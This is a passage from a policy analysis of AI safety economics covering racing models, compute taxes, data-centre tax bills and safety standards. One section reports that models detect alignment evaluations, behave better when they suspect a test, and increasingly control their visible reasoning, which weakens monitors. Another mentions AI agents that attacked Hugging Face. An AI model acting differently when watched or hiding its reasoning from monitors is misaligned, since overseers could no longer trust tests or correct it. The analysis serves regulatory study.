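Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compare slowing down unsafe developers with speeding up safe ones. A developer in their model can skip safety work to move faster, at the risk of losing everything. Suppose skipping it makes development 1.5 times as fast. When the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, careless developers then prevail even though society would be better off with careful ones. At lower risks, society gains more from speed than it loses from accidents,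 so slowing careless developers does more harm than good. Rewarding safe developers avoids this harm in several of the cases they study. The model is only a loose guide to a government's choice between taxes and discounts, because in it careful developers slow or help others by giving up some of their own speed.

In a summary of the work with Emery-Xu and Trager, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen doesn't see price changes alone as an especially promising way to improve safety, and suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. The discount would depend on what a developer does rather than what it is thought to value, so a careless developer could get it only by becoming safer. But the government would have to measure safety, which a plain compute tax doesn't require.

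### The number of developers

The effect of scarce compute may also depend on how many developers are racing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of being first but leaves less for safety. They find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

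Each firm expects to gain from AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (University of Chicago Harris School, 2026).

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes AGI safer when it arrives, because firms use some of the resources for safety, but if there are more, it makes AGI more dangerous. A compute tax that left firms with less to spend would therefore raise the risk in a small industry and lower it in a crowded one. It would also delay AGI in both cases, which could be valuable if governments or researchers used the time well. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting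 those that remain, instead of always taxing or restricting resources.

The critical number depends on quantities that nobody knows, such as the value of winning and the damage from a catastrophe. A government can count the leading developers, but it can't yet tell whether there are more or fewer of them than the critical number.

Other models give conflicting answers on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calibrates a race using a scenario in which three developers at full speed have a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53% with two developers and 81% with four or five. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that the risk is highest with two rivals. In one version of Polborn's example, the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and the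 formula gives a catastrophe risk of 6.7% with two rivals, 6.1% with three and 4.5% with five.

The results differ because the models assign responsibility for the danger differently. Gan's main version divides a given total danger among the developers, so the more developers there are, the less each one's speed adds to it. In Polborn's model, the least cautious developer determines the danger, and anyone who becomes still less cautious bears the full personal loss from a catastrophe however many rivals there are. Extra rivals also make it less likely that a small loss of caution will win the race. When Gan instead assumes that each new developer adds its own danger, developers may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases calculated.

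### What one careful developer can achieve

Caring more about safety doesn't always make a developer more cautious in a race. Polborn finds that developers that value winning differently all choose the same level of caution, and only the most reckless one's preferences determine what that level can be. A more careful developer gains nothing by holding back alone, because its rival still creates the full danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about timing. Because a catastrophe would hurt every competitor alike, its size doesn't affect when each one chooses to deploy.

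These results are bleak for motivated developers, but they depend on the assumption that holding back doesn't change what rivals do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm commits to a slower and safer approach, and its rivals believe it can't easily reverse that commitment, they slow down as well, and all the firms may end up better off.

Gan's results are more mixed. A little restraint by one developer makes its rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of developers. Otherwise the rivals speed up. The condition always holds with two developers, but the prize must be more than three times as large with three developers and more than 15 times as large with five. In the calibrated race, greater restraint by one developer does slow the others, but much less than a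 rule that binds them all.

Such a rule matters because each developer has strong private reasons to move fast. In Gan's model, developers acting together would accept another month of delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A developer in the race requires 8.3 points, about 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the developer's chance of beating its rivals, and the rest comes from its ignoring the risk that its speed creates for them. In the model, a common rule on research would stretch the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

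### How racing offsets taxes and standards

A tax would have to be severe to delay development for long. If each developer in Gan's model used half as much compute for research, the dangerous period would last 22 months instead of 18. The delay is short because available compute doubles every six months, so a developer that starts slowly has more of it later. Gan's figures imply that the four-month delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 65% at best. A 12-month delay would lower it to 47%, but would require cutting the share of compute used for research from 50% to under 8%. Developers could partly offset a general compute shortage by moving compute from customers to research. Gan's model overstates their incentive to do this because it leaves out the revenue they would lose.

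Racing also makes safety standards less effective. Gan considers a rule that makes every developer use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but developers also raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. When Gan makes safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if developers kept their old pace, but it falls only to 66% because they speed up. The faster pace cancels about a quarter of the reduction. A safety minimum still lowers the risk substantially in this model, but it doesn't remove the reward for arriving first.

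The reward for being first doesn't always make developers rush. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers that can release a product now or wait. Each may release too early because it wants an advantage over the other, especially if their technologies are so similar that either both or neither are likely to be safe. But if testing before release reveals little, each may also wait too long, hoping to learn from the other's mistakes. A tax on training compute doesn't change the advantage of being first or the value of watching a rival.

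Competition can increase safety effort against everyday errors. In Tsoy's model, competition for customers generally leads firms that use the same AI provider to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A legal minimum raises safety investment further, but a strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

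## How well does training compute track the harm that a tax should price?

A tax on training compute would work like a tax on harm if every unit of compute caused the same expected harm. But the harm also depends on how carefully a developer tests and guards its model, and on what people later do with it. Two developers that use the same amount of compute owe the same tax, even if one takes far more care than the other.

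### The cost of taxing a proxy

Governments often tax something related to a harm because they can't measure the harm itself. Cigarette taxes, for example, are the same for a person who smokes alone outdoors as for one who smokes in a crowded room. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, show how to calculate what such a tax loses. (Their lead author, Mark Jacobsen, is not the Jacobsen whose model compares standards with subsidies.)

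The tax error is the difference between the tax on a product and the harm it does. If the tax is $1 too low, people buy some units that do more harm than they are worth. If it is $2 too low, people buy twice as many such units, and the average loss on each is twice as large. The loss therefore grows with the square of the error:

*loss = ½ × response of quantity to price × sum of squared tax errors*

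If a government can tax only compute, its best tax is the regression line that predicts harm from compute, which is the straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The regression's R² is the share of the variation in harm that the line explains. Under certain conditions, it is also the share of the ideal tax's benefit that the compute tax achieves. Both taxes' benefits are measured against a flat fee equal to the average harm, not against having no tax.

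Suppose there are four types of AI model. Each unit of compute causes $1 million of expected harm if the developer is careful and $3 million if it is careless. The best tax on compute is then $2 million a unit. All amounts in the table except compute are in millions of dollars per model.

| Type of model | Compute | Expected harm | Flat fee | Compute tax | Tax on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, careful | 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
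| Small, careless | 10 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Large, careful | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Large, careless | 20 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

The squared errors add up to 1,400 for the flat fee, 1,000 for the compute tax and zero for the tax on harm. R² is therefore 400/1,400, so the compute tax achieves 29% of the possible improvement over the flat fee. All of that improvement comes from charging large models more than small ones, so R² would be zero if every model used the same compute.

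The compute tax can still be useful even with a low R². With no tax, the squared errors would add up to 5,000. If every type of model responds equally to price and none is a substitute for another, the compute tax removes 80% of the loss from leaving harm untaxed. The flat fee removes 72%, so in this example it achieves most of the compute tax's gain.

American fuel-economy rules are based on how much petrol a car burns per mile, but its lifetime emissions also depend on how many miles it lasts. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues find that fuel-economy ratings explain only 29% of the variation in lifetime emissions between car models, the same R² as in the example. By contrast, using an older and less accurate test of fuel economy still achieves more than 95% of the ideal policy's gain. Counting compute more precisely would similarly do little to improve a compute tax if most of the variation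 in harm came from differences in care.

The R² result holds only if demand is linear in price and tax errors are unrelated both to how strongly buyers respond to price and to which products they treat as substitutes. The condition on tax errors is doubtful for AI, because large models probably compete mainly with other large models. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues show that R² then tends to overstate what the tax achieves, all else equal.

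The result also assumes that the harm from each product stays the same whatever the tax, a condition that matters more for safety effort. It therefore measures only how well a tax changes which models developers train. In the example, the developer of a large careless model could reduce the model's harm from $60 million to $20 million by becoming careful. This would save the developer $40 million under a tax on harm but nothing under a compute tax. R² leaves out this difference, which is the main reason to want a tax on harm.

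Nobody can calculate R² for real AI models yet, because that would require estimating the expected harm from each one. Even a good estimate of R² made before a tax began would probably be too high afterwards, since the tax would give developers a reason to shift to dangerous activities that use little taxed compute.

### How developers could pay less without doing less harm

Improving training algorithms is the most obvious way to lower the tax without lowering the harm. Gordon and Patel point out that the base of a training tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given model halved every year, the tax on that model would fall from $100 million to $12.5 million in three years, although the model would be just as dangerous. The government could double the rate each year to compensate, but it would then overcharge any developer whose methods had not improved.

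A compute tax encourages developers to use less compute, just as a pollution tax encourages factories to pollute less. This is useful if the aim is to save electricity, but it could be harmful if the aim is safety, because careless developers that previously could not afford to train a dangerous model can copy the more efficient algorithms.

Developers can also move compute from training to use. A model often gives better answers when it uses more compute on each question, so a developer facing a training tax could train a smaller model and run it for longer. This shift might still reduce some kinds of harm, because a criminal who steals a model that needs a lot of compute for every answer can't use it on many targets at once. But it does less to reduce harm from a model that runs in its developer's own data centres, where compute is plentiful.

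Reinforcement learning makes it harder to define training, because each of the model's attempts at a task involves running it, just as a customer would. A tax law has to specify whether these attempts count as training, and whether failed experiments do. If only the final run is taxable, a developer can do most of its research tax-free. If everything is taxable, the tax also makes experiments that improve safety more expensive, which can lower safety.

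A broad definition would also affect smaller companies. Most companies that build AI products adapt somebody else's model by training it further. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on all training could lead them to use the original model unchanged, even where more training would be beneficial. For example, a hospital would pay tax for training a general model to refuse unsafe medical requests.

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them, which can take much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. The original developer then pays most of the tax, while the imitator pays little for a model that may be almost as capable at the copied tasks. If the imitator doesn't copy the safeguards, the tax falls mainly on the more careful developer. A government could add the original model's compute to the imitator's bill,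 but it would need to know where the imitator's training data came from.

### Should a tax fall on training, use or chips?

Zvi Mowshowitz argues for taxing training in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model. He was responding to a proposal for a small tax on each call a program makes to a language model, meant to discourage people from leaving models running in a loop. He objects that calls cost so little that only a very high tax would change behaviour. Users would then pack more work into each call, and developers would train the most powerful models they could to make each call worth the tax.

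He considers large training runs the greater danger and wants the tax on them to rise faster than their size. He also expects a training tax to be easier to enforce. Big training runs are easier to find than individual uses, and if officials miss one, they can still check whether the developer paid once the model is in use. A tax on use would have to cover people running models on their own computers.

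The essay's claim that use carries relatively little risk now looks weaker. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did their damage while running, and OpenAI would have paid the same training tax whether it ran one agent or 1,200. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing use when harm grows with use, and production when the harm is hard to reverse. Releasing a powerful open model without safeguards is hard to reverse, so taxing its training would make more sense than taxing its use.

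*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) describes a Brookings working paper on public finance in which Korinek and Lockwood distinguish taxes on the stock of compute, such as chips and data centres, from taxes on the flow of AI services. They are more sympathetic to taxing the flow, provided the tax exempts purchases by businesses. The exemption would avoid making AI more expensive for companies that use it to produce something else.

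In their position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage charge on tokens sold to final users. They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations because a more efficient model can produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, which would halve a tax on operations but leave a token tax unchanged. But tokens are also a poor proxy for harm. A thousand tokens of instructions for a cyberattack would carry the same tax as a thousand tokens of poetry, and the business exemption would leave a company's agents untaxed however much harm they did.

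Albrecht opposes any tax on compute, partly because compute is an input to many other things, from drug discovery to weather forecasting. A well-known result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees holds that governments should tax what people finally buy rather than inputs, because taxing inputs makes production less efficient. Albrecht quotes Korinek and Lockwood's comparison of a compute tax to “taxing steel during the industrial revolution”.

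This is a strong argument against using a compute tax to raise money, but a weaker one against using it to reduce harm. Albrecht accepts that a tax should equal the harm an activity does to others. He doubts that anyone knows whether the side effects of compute are harmful on balance, since making chips cheaper and more capable also benefits people who never paid for the improvement. If the side effects are beneficial on balance, the right policy would be a subsidy.

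The harm from computing probably differs between a weather forecast and the training of a leading AI model, so a safety tax should apply to as little harmless computing as possible. But Albrecht also points out that companies can escape a narrow definition of taxable compute by relabelling what they use, while a broad definition taxes everything with a processor. That objection applies whatever the purpose of the tax. He adds that compute can move to other countries, which limits what one government can do.

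### Thresholds, rising rates and credits

A threshold can exempt most harmless computing. Suppose the tax is $1 million a unit and runs of up to 15 units are exempt. If crossing the threshold made the whole run taxable, adding a 16th unit would raise a developer's tax from zero to $16 million. If only the excess were taxable, the developer would owe $1 million. Under either rule, a developer could split a 20-unit project into two 10-unit models and pay nothing. Faivre and Cen call such thresholds brittle for this reason.

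A tax rate that rises with the size of a training run, as Mowshowitz proposes, gives developers a reason to split runs of every size. Suppose the tax in millions of dollars is compute squared, divided by 100. A developer then owes $4 million for a 20-unit model, but only $2 million in total for two 10-unit models. The lower tax is fine if two smaller models are less dangerous than one large one. But a developer could train a model with 10 units, call it finished, and use another 10 to turn it into a "new" model, which would have 20 units of training but be taxed at the lower amount.

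The government could prevent this by adding up all the compute that went into a model and its predecessors. The twenty-first unit would then cost $410,000, while the first unit of a new model would cost $10,000. A small company that wanted to improve the safety of somebody else's large model would have to pay the high rate.

A credit for verified safety work can distinguish careful developers from careless ones of the same size, which neither a threshold nor a rising rate does. In the earlier example, a tax of $3 million a unit, with a credit of $2 million a unit for careful developers, would match the harm from all four types of model. The developer of a large careless model would save $40 million by becoming careful.

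But the credit's accuracy depends on how well the test for it measures real care. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for models that do well on safety benchmarks, and warn that companies may learn to pass the test without reducing the risk. In the example, a careless developer that did this would pay a third of the tax it should. If half of the careless developers did this, the squared tax errors would be as large as under the plain compute tax of $2 million a unit. The credit would still encourage the others to take more care if real care was their cheapest way to pass.

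A credit for every unit of safety effort works like a uniform subsidy, while a credit for reaching a fixed minimum works more like a safety standard that developers can pay to ignore.

### What the American proposals would tax

Several tax proposals appeared in the United States in 2026, but none of the main ones was designed to make AI models safer. The most ambitious comes from Senator Ron Wyden. In August, the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff set out a tax on data centres' gross receipts (sales before costs) at a low single-digit percentage, in *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. The staff want money for communities and workers affected by the data-centre boom, and say the proposals will not end data-centre development.

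Wyden has since turned the white paper into a draft bill, but the rate is still undecided. The bill would also deny data centres four widely available tax benefits, as the Cato Institute explains in *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*. One is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase.

The white paper addresses a problem that a compute tax would also face. A company that trains models in its own data centres doesn't sell the compute, so it has no receipts to tax. For the largest operators and customers, the government would calculate minimum receipts by adding a profit margin to the data centre's costs. This method treats an hour of safety testing like any other hour of computing. It could also raise the tax on a company that hired more guards to protect its models from theft, because the costs include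 wages.

A tax on receipts also doesn't depend on profit. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, warn that a 4% tax on receipts can take 40% of a company's net income, or even 200%. A company with sales of $100 million and costs of $90 million would owe $4 million, or 40% of its $10 million profit. If it spent another $5 million on safety, it would still owe $4 million, which would be 80% of its remaining profit.

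Representative Andrea Salinas's proposed *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* would tax electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres with a capacity above 1 megawatt. Her office expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year (*Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers*, 2026). The money would go in equal parts to conservation, housing, hazardous waste clean-up, roads and energy projects.

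Such a tax would hardly affect the decision to train a model. A training run that used 100 megawatts continuously for 100 days would consume 240 million kilowatt-hours and incur a tax of $2.4 million, less than 1% of the cost of developing a $300 million model. The bill would also tax electricity at the same rate whether it was used to stream films or to train a model that could help build a weapon.

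Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054) would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centres and make operators report their electricity and water use. Lautz and colleagues estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Most of this is tax that companies would otherwise pay later, and by 2034 the change would start to reduce annual revenue. The bill would exempt buildings with a high environmental rating, which rewards verified good practice. A safety tax could similarly exempt audited developers, but it couldn't rely on environmental ratings, which don't assess the models inside the building.

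Virginia already has a tax of this kind. Techstrong.it reports that the state is charging data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from 1 July 2026 until the end of June 2028. The state can keep up to $600 million a year, and operators may get back anything above that. The refund suits a state that needs a fixed sum for its budget, but it would lower the effective tax per kilowatt-hour as electricity use grew past the cap, which a tax meant to reduce harm would not do.

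| Measure | What it taxes or changes | Main purpose | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's draft bill | Data centres' gross receipts and tax benefits | Money for affected workers and communities | Draft |
| Salinas's bill, H.R. 10102 | Data centres' electricity | Money for five public funds | Not enacted; sent to committees in August |
| Warner's bill, S. 5054 | AI data centres' depreciation | Ending a tax benefit; reporting of electricity and water use | Not enacted; introduced in July |
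| Virginia's tax | Data centres' electricity | Money for the state budget | In force |

Other proposals have similar aims. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax data centres to share AI's gains and offset household electricity costs, according to Jacobs's *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. Larger data centres would pay more, which sounds like Mowshowitz's rising rate, though the purpose differs. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a 10% tax on data centres' gross revenue, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

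In *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), the law firm Akin expects members to reintroduce their proposals when the new Congress meets in 2027. It considers a separate data-centre tax law unlikely but thinks Congress could add some of the measures to a larger bill. It expects that removing existing tax benefits will be easier than passing Wyden's new tax, partly because some Republicans also support removing them. Wyden will chair the Senate Finance Committee, which gives his proposal a better chance of passing than most drafts have.

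A tax that doesn't change developers' behaviour could still improve safety if it paid for oversight. Faivre and Cen report that Congress allotted up to $10 million in 2026 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. One per cent of the revenue expected from Salinas's tax would be $17.6 million, but her bill gives none of the revenue to AI oversight. The Democratic staff have asked for comments on how to spend the money from Wyden's tax, and his stated priority is to help people harmed by AI's economic effects.

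## What can a safety standard require, and how can it fail?

In the economic models, a regulator chooses a level of safety effort and can tell whether each developer reaches it. Actual AI laws rarely set such a level. They mostly require developers to follow certain procedures or publish certain information, and each developer still decides how much safety work to do.

### What the rules require

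The European Union comes closest to requiring a result. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The Act doesn't say how much risk may remain. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models and restrict their market access since 2 August 2026. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

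California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies more on disclosure. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow their own frameworks for managing risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims.

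SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold as SB 53, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to Anthropic. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days.

Senator Warner's proposed Secure AI Act has no compute threshold. It would cover any model that performs well on tasks that pose serious risks to national security or public safety, or that somebody could modify to do so. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to such a model at least 21 days before release. The NSA could offer advice, but the developer wouldn't need its approval or have to fix the problems it found. After the 21 days, the developer could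 release the model even if the NSA hadn't finished testing it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes the strictest plan. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) summarises its five principles. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed bodies would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a much more capable model to improve its successors. An agency would set capability thresholds and could block any model that crossed one without adequate safeguards.

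| Rule | Models covered | Main requirement | Who sets the level of safety | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose, above 10²⁵ operations | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports, security | The developer, subject to the Commission's judgement | In force |
| SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | A published framework and incident reports | The developer | In force |
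| RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as SB 53 | The developer | Enacted |
| Warner's Secure AI Act | Those with dangerous capabilities | 21 days of NSA access | The developer | Bill |
| Amodei's plan | Those of leading developers | Tests, evaluators, a waiting period, safeguards | An agency | Proposal |

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, although the White House may resist. King & Spalding thinks Warner's bills are unlikely to pass in their current form before January.

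### Compute as a trigger

A threshold can work with a rougher measure of compute than a tax can, but the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations now misses some of the most capable models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Grok 4, an older model, took about five times the threshold.

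*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶. But efficient developers can evidently build strong models below that threshold, much as they could pay less compute tax without reducing harm.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations on its own failed to catch the Hugging Face incident. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. A critic quoted by Hot Air objects that leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations, so the lower threshold would catch models trained with 1% as much compute. Both points can be true if developers differ greatly in efficiency, because a low threshold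 would then catch efficient developers' strong models along with other companies' weak ones.

Warner's definition avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it, and a developer that would rather not know has little reason to test thoroughly. The bill would create a board to design and update the tests.

### Which rules would bind on a developer that doesn't care?

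Under a disclosure law, the motivated developer in the earlier example can publish a plan for its usual 3 units of safety work, and the unmotivated developer can publish a plan for its usual 1. Both comply, and total effort stays the same unless customers or journalists punish the developer with the weaker plan. California's SB 53 also gives a company a reason to promise less, because the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

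Even a company with a good safety record may write a separate document to satisfy the law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, separate from the policy it means "for real". He doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they wanted to.

Warner's bill would be more binding, but a developer could choose to pay the fines instead of complying. The fines start at $100,000 a day, after a warning and seven days to comply. A year of fines at that rate would total $36.5 million, about 12% of a $300 million development cost. A developer that complied would only have to hand over its model and wait.

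The European fines can be much larger. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, and losing access to the market could cost it more. Of the laws in force, the AI Act therefore has the best chance of changing what an unmotivated developer does. But the Commission would have to show that the developer's safety work was inadequate, which is hard when the Act sets no numerical standard for it.

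Amodei's plan would go further because an agency could stop a developer from training a model. But the agency would have to decide which safeguards are adequate. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports the power to block models but thinks the state of risk assessment makes contested judgement calls unavoidable. He would rather limit the compute that developers spend on AI research, which avoids judging each model's safety.

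The waiting period needs no such judgement either. Lifland's group estimates that a period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. A careless developer could do nothing about safety during that period, because the rule requires only delay. However, Amodei would allow narrow exceptions for safety work. A developer could then use its best model for safety research before it could use it to make stronger models, which would make safety work easier relative to making stronger models.

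Somebody would still have to check what the developer was using its model for. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety. It adds that outsiders never saw the original date for the training run that Anthropic says it delayed. The best evidence of the delay is that Anthropic mentioned it in its prospectus in October, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. A safety law could likewise deter false reports by penalising them more heavily than poor results.

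Evaluators inside the company could check more than documents, as bank supervisors do. But Mowshowitz notes that companies limit evaluators' access, partly to protect trade secrets. Hot Air argues that the available evaluators are too close to Anthropic to be independent. Government staff could do the evaluations instead, if governments can hire people with the necessary skills.

### Work that the standard doesn't count

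A developer may meet a standard by moving people away from safety work that the standard doesn't cover. Suppose a developer does two kinds of safety work: testing, which the standard covers, and monitoring, which it doesn't. The first unit of each is worth $6 million to the developer, and each further unit of the same kind is worth $1 million less than the one before. Both kinds need the same specialists, so the next unit of either costs $1 million for every unit of testing or monitoring the developer is already doing.

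Without a law, the developer does 2 units of testing and 2 units of monitoring. If the law requires 3 units of testing, specialists become scarcer and the developer cuts monitoring to 1.5 units. Total effort rises only from 4 units to 4.5, because the cut in monitoring offsets half of the extra testing. The law still reduces harm if a unit of monitoring prevents less than twice as much harm as a unit of testing.

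A more motivated developer that valued the first unit of each kind at $9 million would already be doing 3 units of both, so the law wouldn't affect it. The loss therefore comes from developers that did less monitoring to begin with, except those that did none, since they can't cut any. Displacement is a reason to count more kinds of safety work, but in this example it isn't a reason to give up the standard.

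### Models that recognise a test

A standard that requires certain results depends on tests, and AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose a standard allows a model to misbehave in at most 1% of test runs, and a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it thinks a task is real but in 0.5% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, it misbehaves in 0.88% of them and passes. In ordinary use, where it thinks tasks are real, it would misbehave more than ten times as often. Given the institute's 96% figure, a regulator can't assume that Mythos took the tests for ordinary work, though the figure alone doesn't show that suspicion made it behave better.

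Regulators could rely more on records of real use, which is one reason to put evaluators inside companies and require incident reports. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wants direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors. He expects that separate monitoring models can still catch misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if developers improve these monitors as their main models grow. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家) reports his warning that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning when instructed. Monitors that read this reasoning may therefore become less reliable too.

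A plain compute tax doesn't depend on a model's behaviour in tests, although a tax credit for verified safety would.

### A minimum that becomes the norm

In the model by Jacobsen and colleagues, motivated developers don't cut their safety effort to the legal minimum just because one exists, but real companies might. Customers may treat compliance as proof that an AI model is safe, and courts may treat it as reasonable care. Managers may then ask why they are paying for more than the standard requires.

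The damage depends on how high the minimum is. In the running example, average effort is 1.8 units without a law. A standard of 2 raises the average to 2.4 if the motivated developers stay at 3, and to 2 if they all drop to the minimum. A standard of 1.5 raises it to 2.1 if they stay at 3, but lowers it to 1.5 if they all drop to the minimum. A standard is therefore certain not to lower average effort only if it is at least as high as the industry's existing average.

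Amodei's answer, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, is to leave states free to pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the AI law. Liability gives a company something to gain from safety work above the minimum.

Amodei also thinks that competition for staff raises standards. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. If so, rivals may be copying practices that matter less to recruits than they seem to, though this could still improve safety.

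### A weak rule on the wrong company

A weak minimum can lower safety even if nobody treats it as a norm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for instance into a medical chatbot. The developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

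In the simplest case, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally,

*developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the developer provides)²*

*specialist's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the specialist adds)²*

Each company gains 0.5 from another unit of safety, so it stops adding safety when the next unit would cost 0.5. This happens at 0.25, which makes final safety 0.5.

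Suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than it would have reached anyway. The developer then provides no safety, because it knows the specialist must meet the standard regardless. The specialist does all the safety work and barely breaks even. The developer's profit rises from 0.188 to 0.245, and the product is less safe than it was before the law.

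The table applies the model's formulas to this case and several others.

| Legal minimum | Safety provided by the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
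| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the companies split revenue equally, any safety minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety to that minimum. A lower minimum has no effect, because the developer would rather do its share and sell a better product. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum lowers safety for any split that gives each company some revenue. The range of these minimums is wider when the developer gets a larger share.

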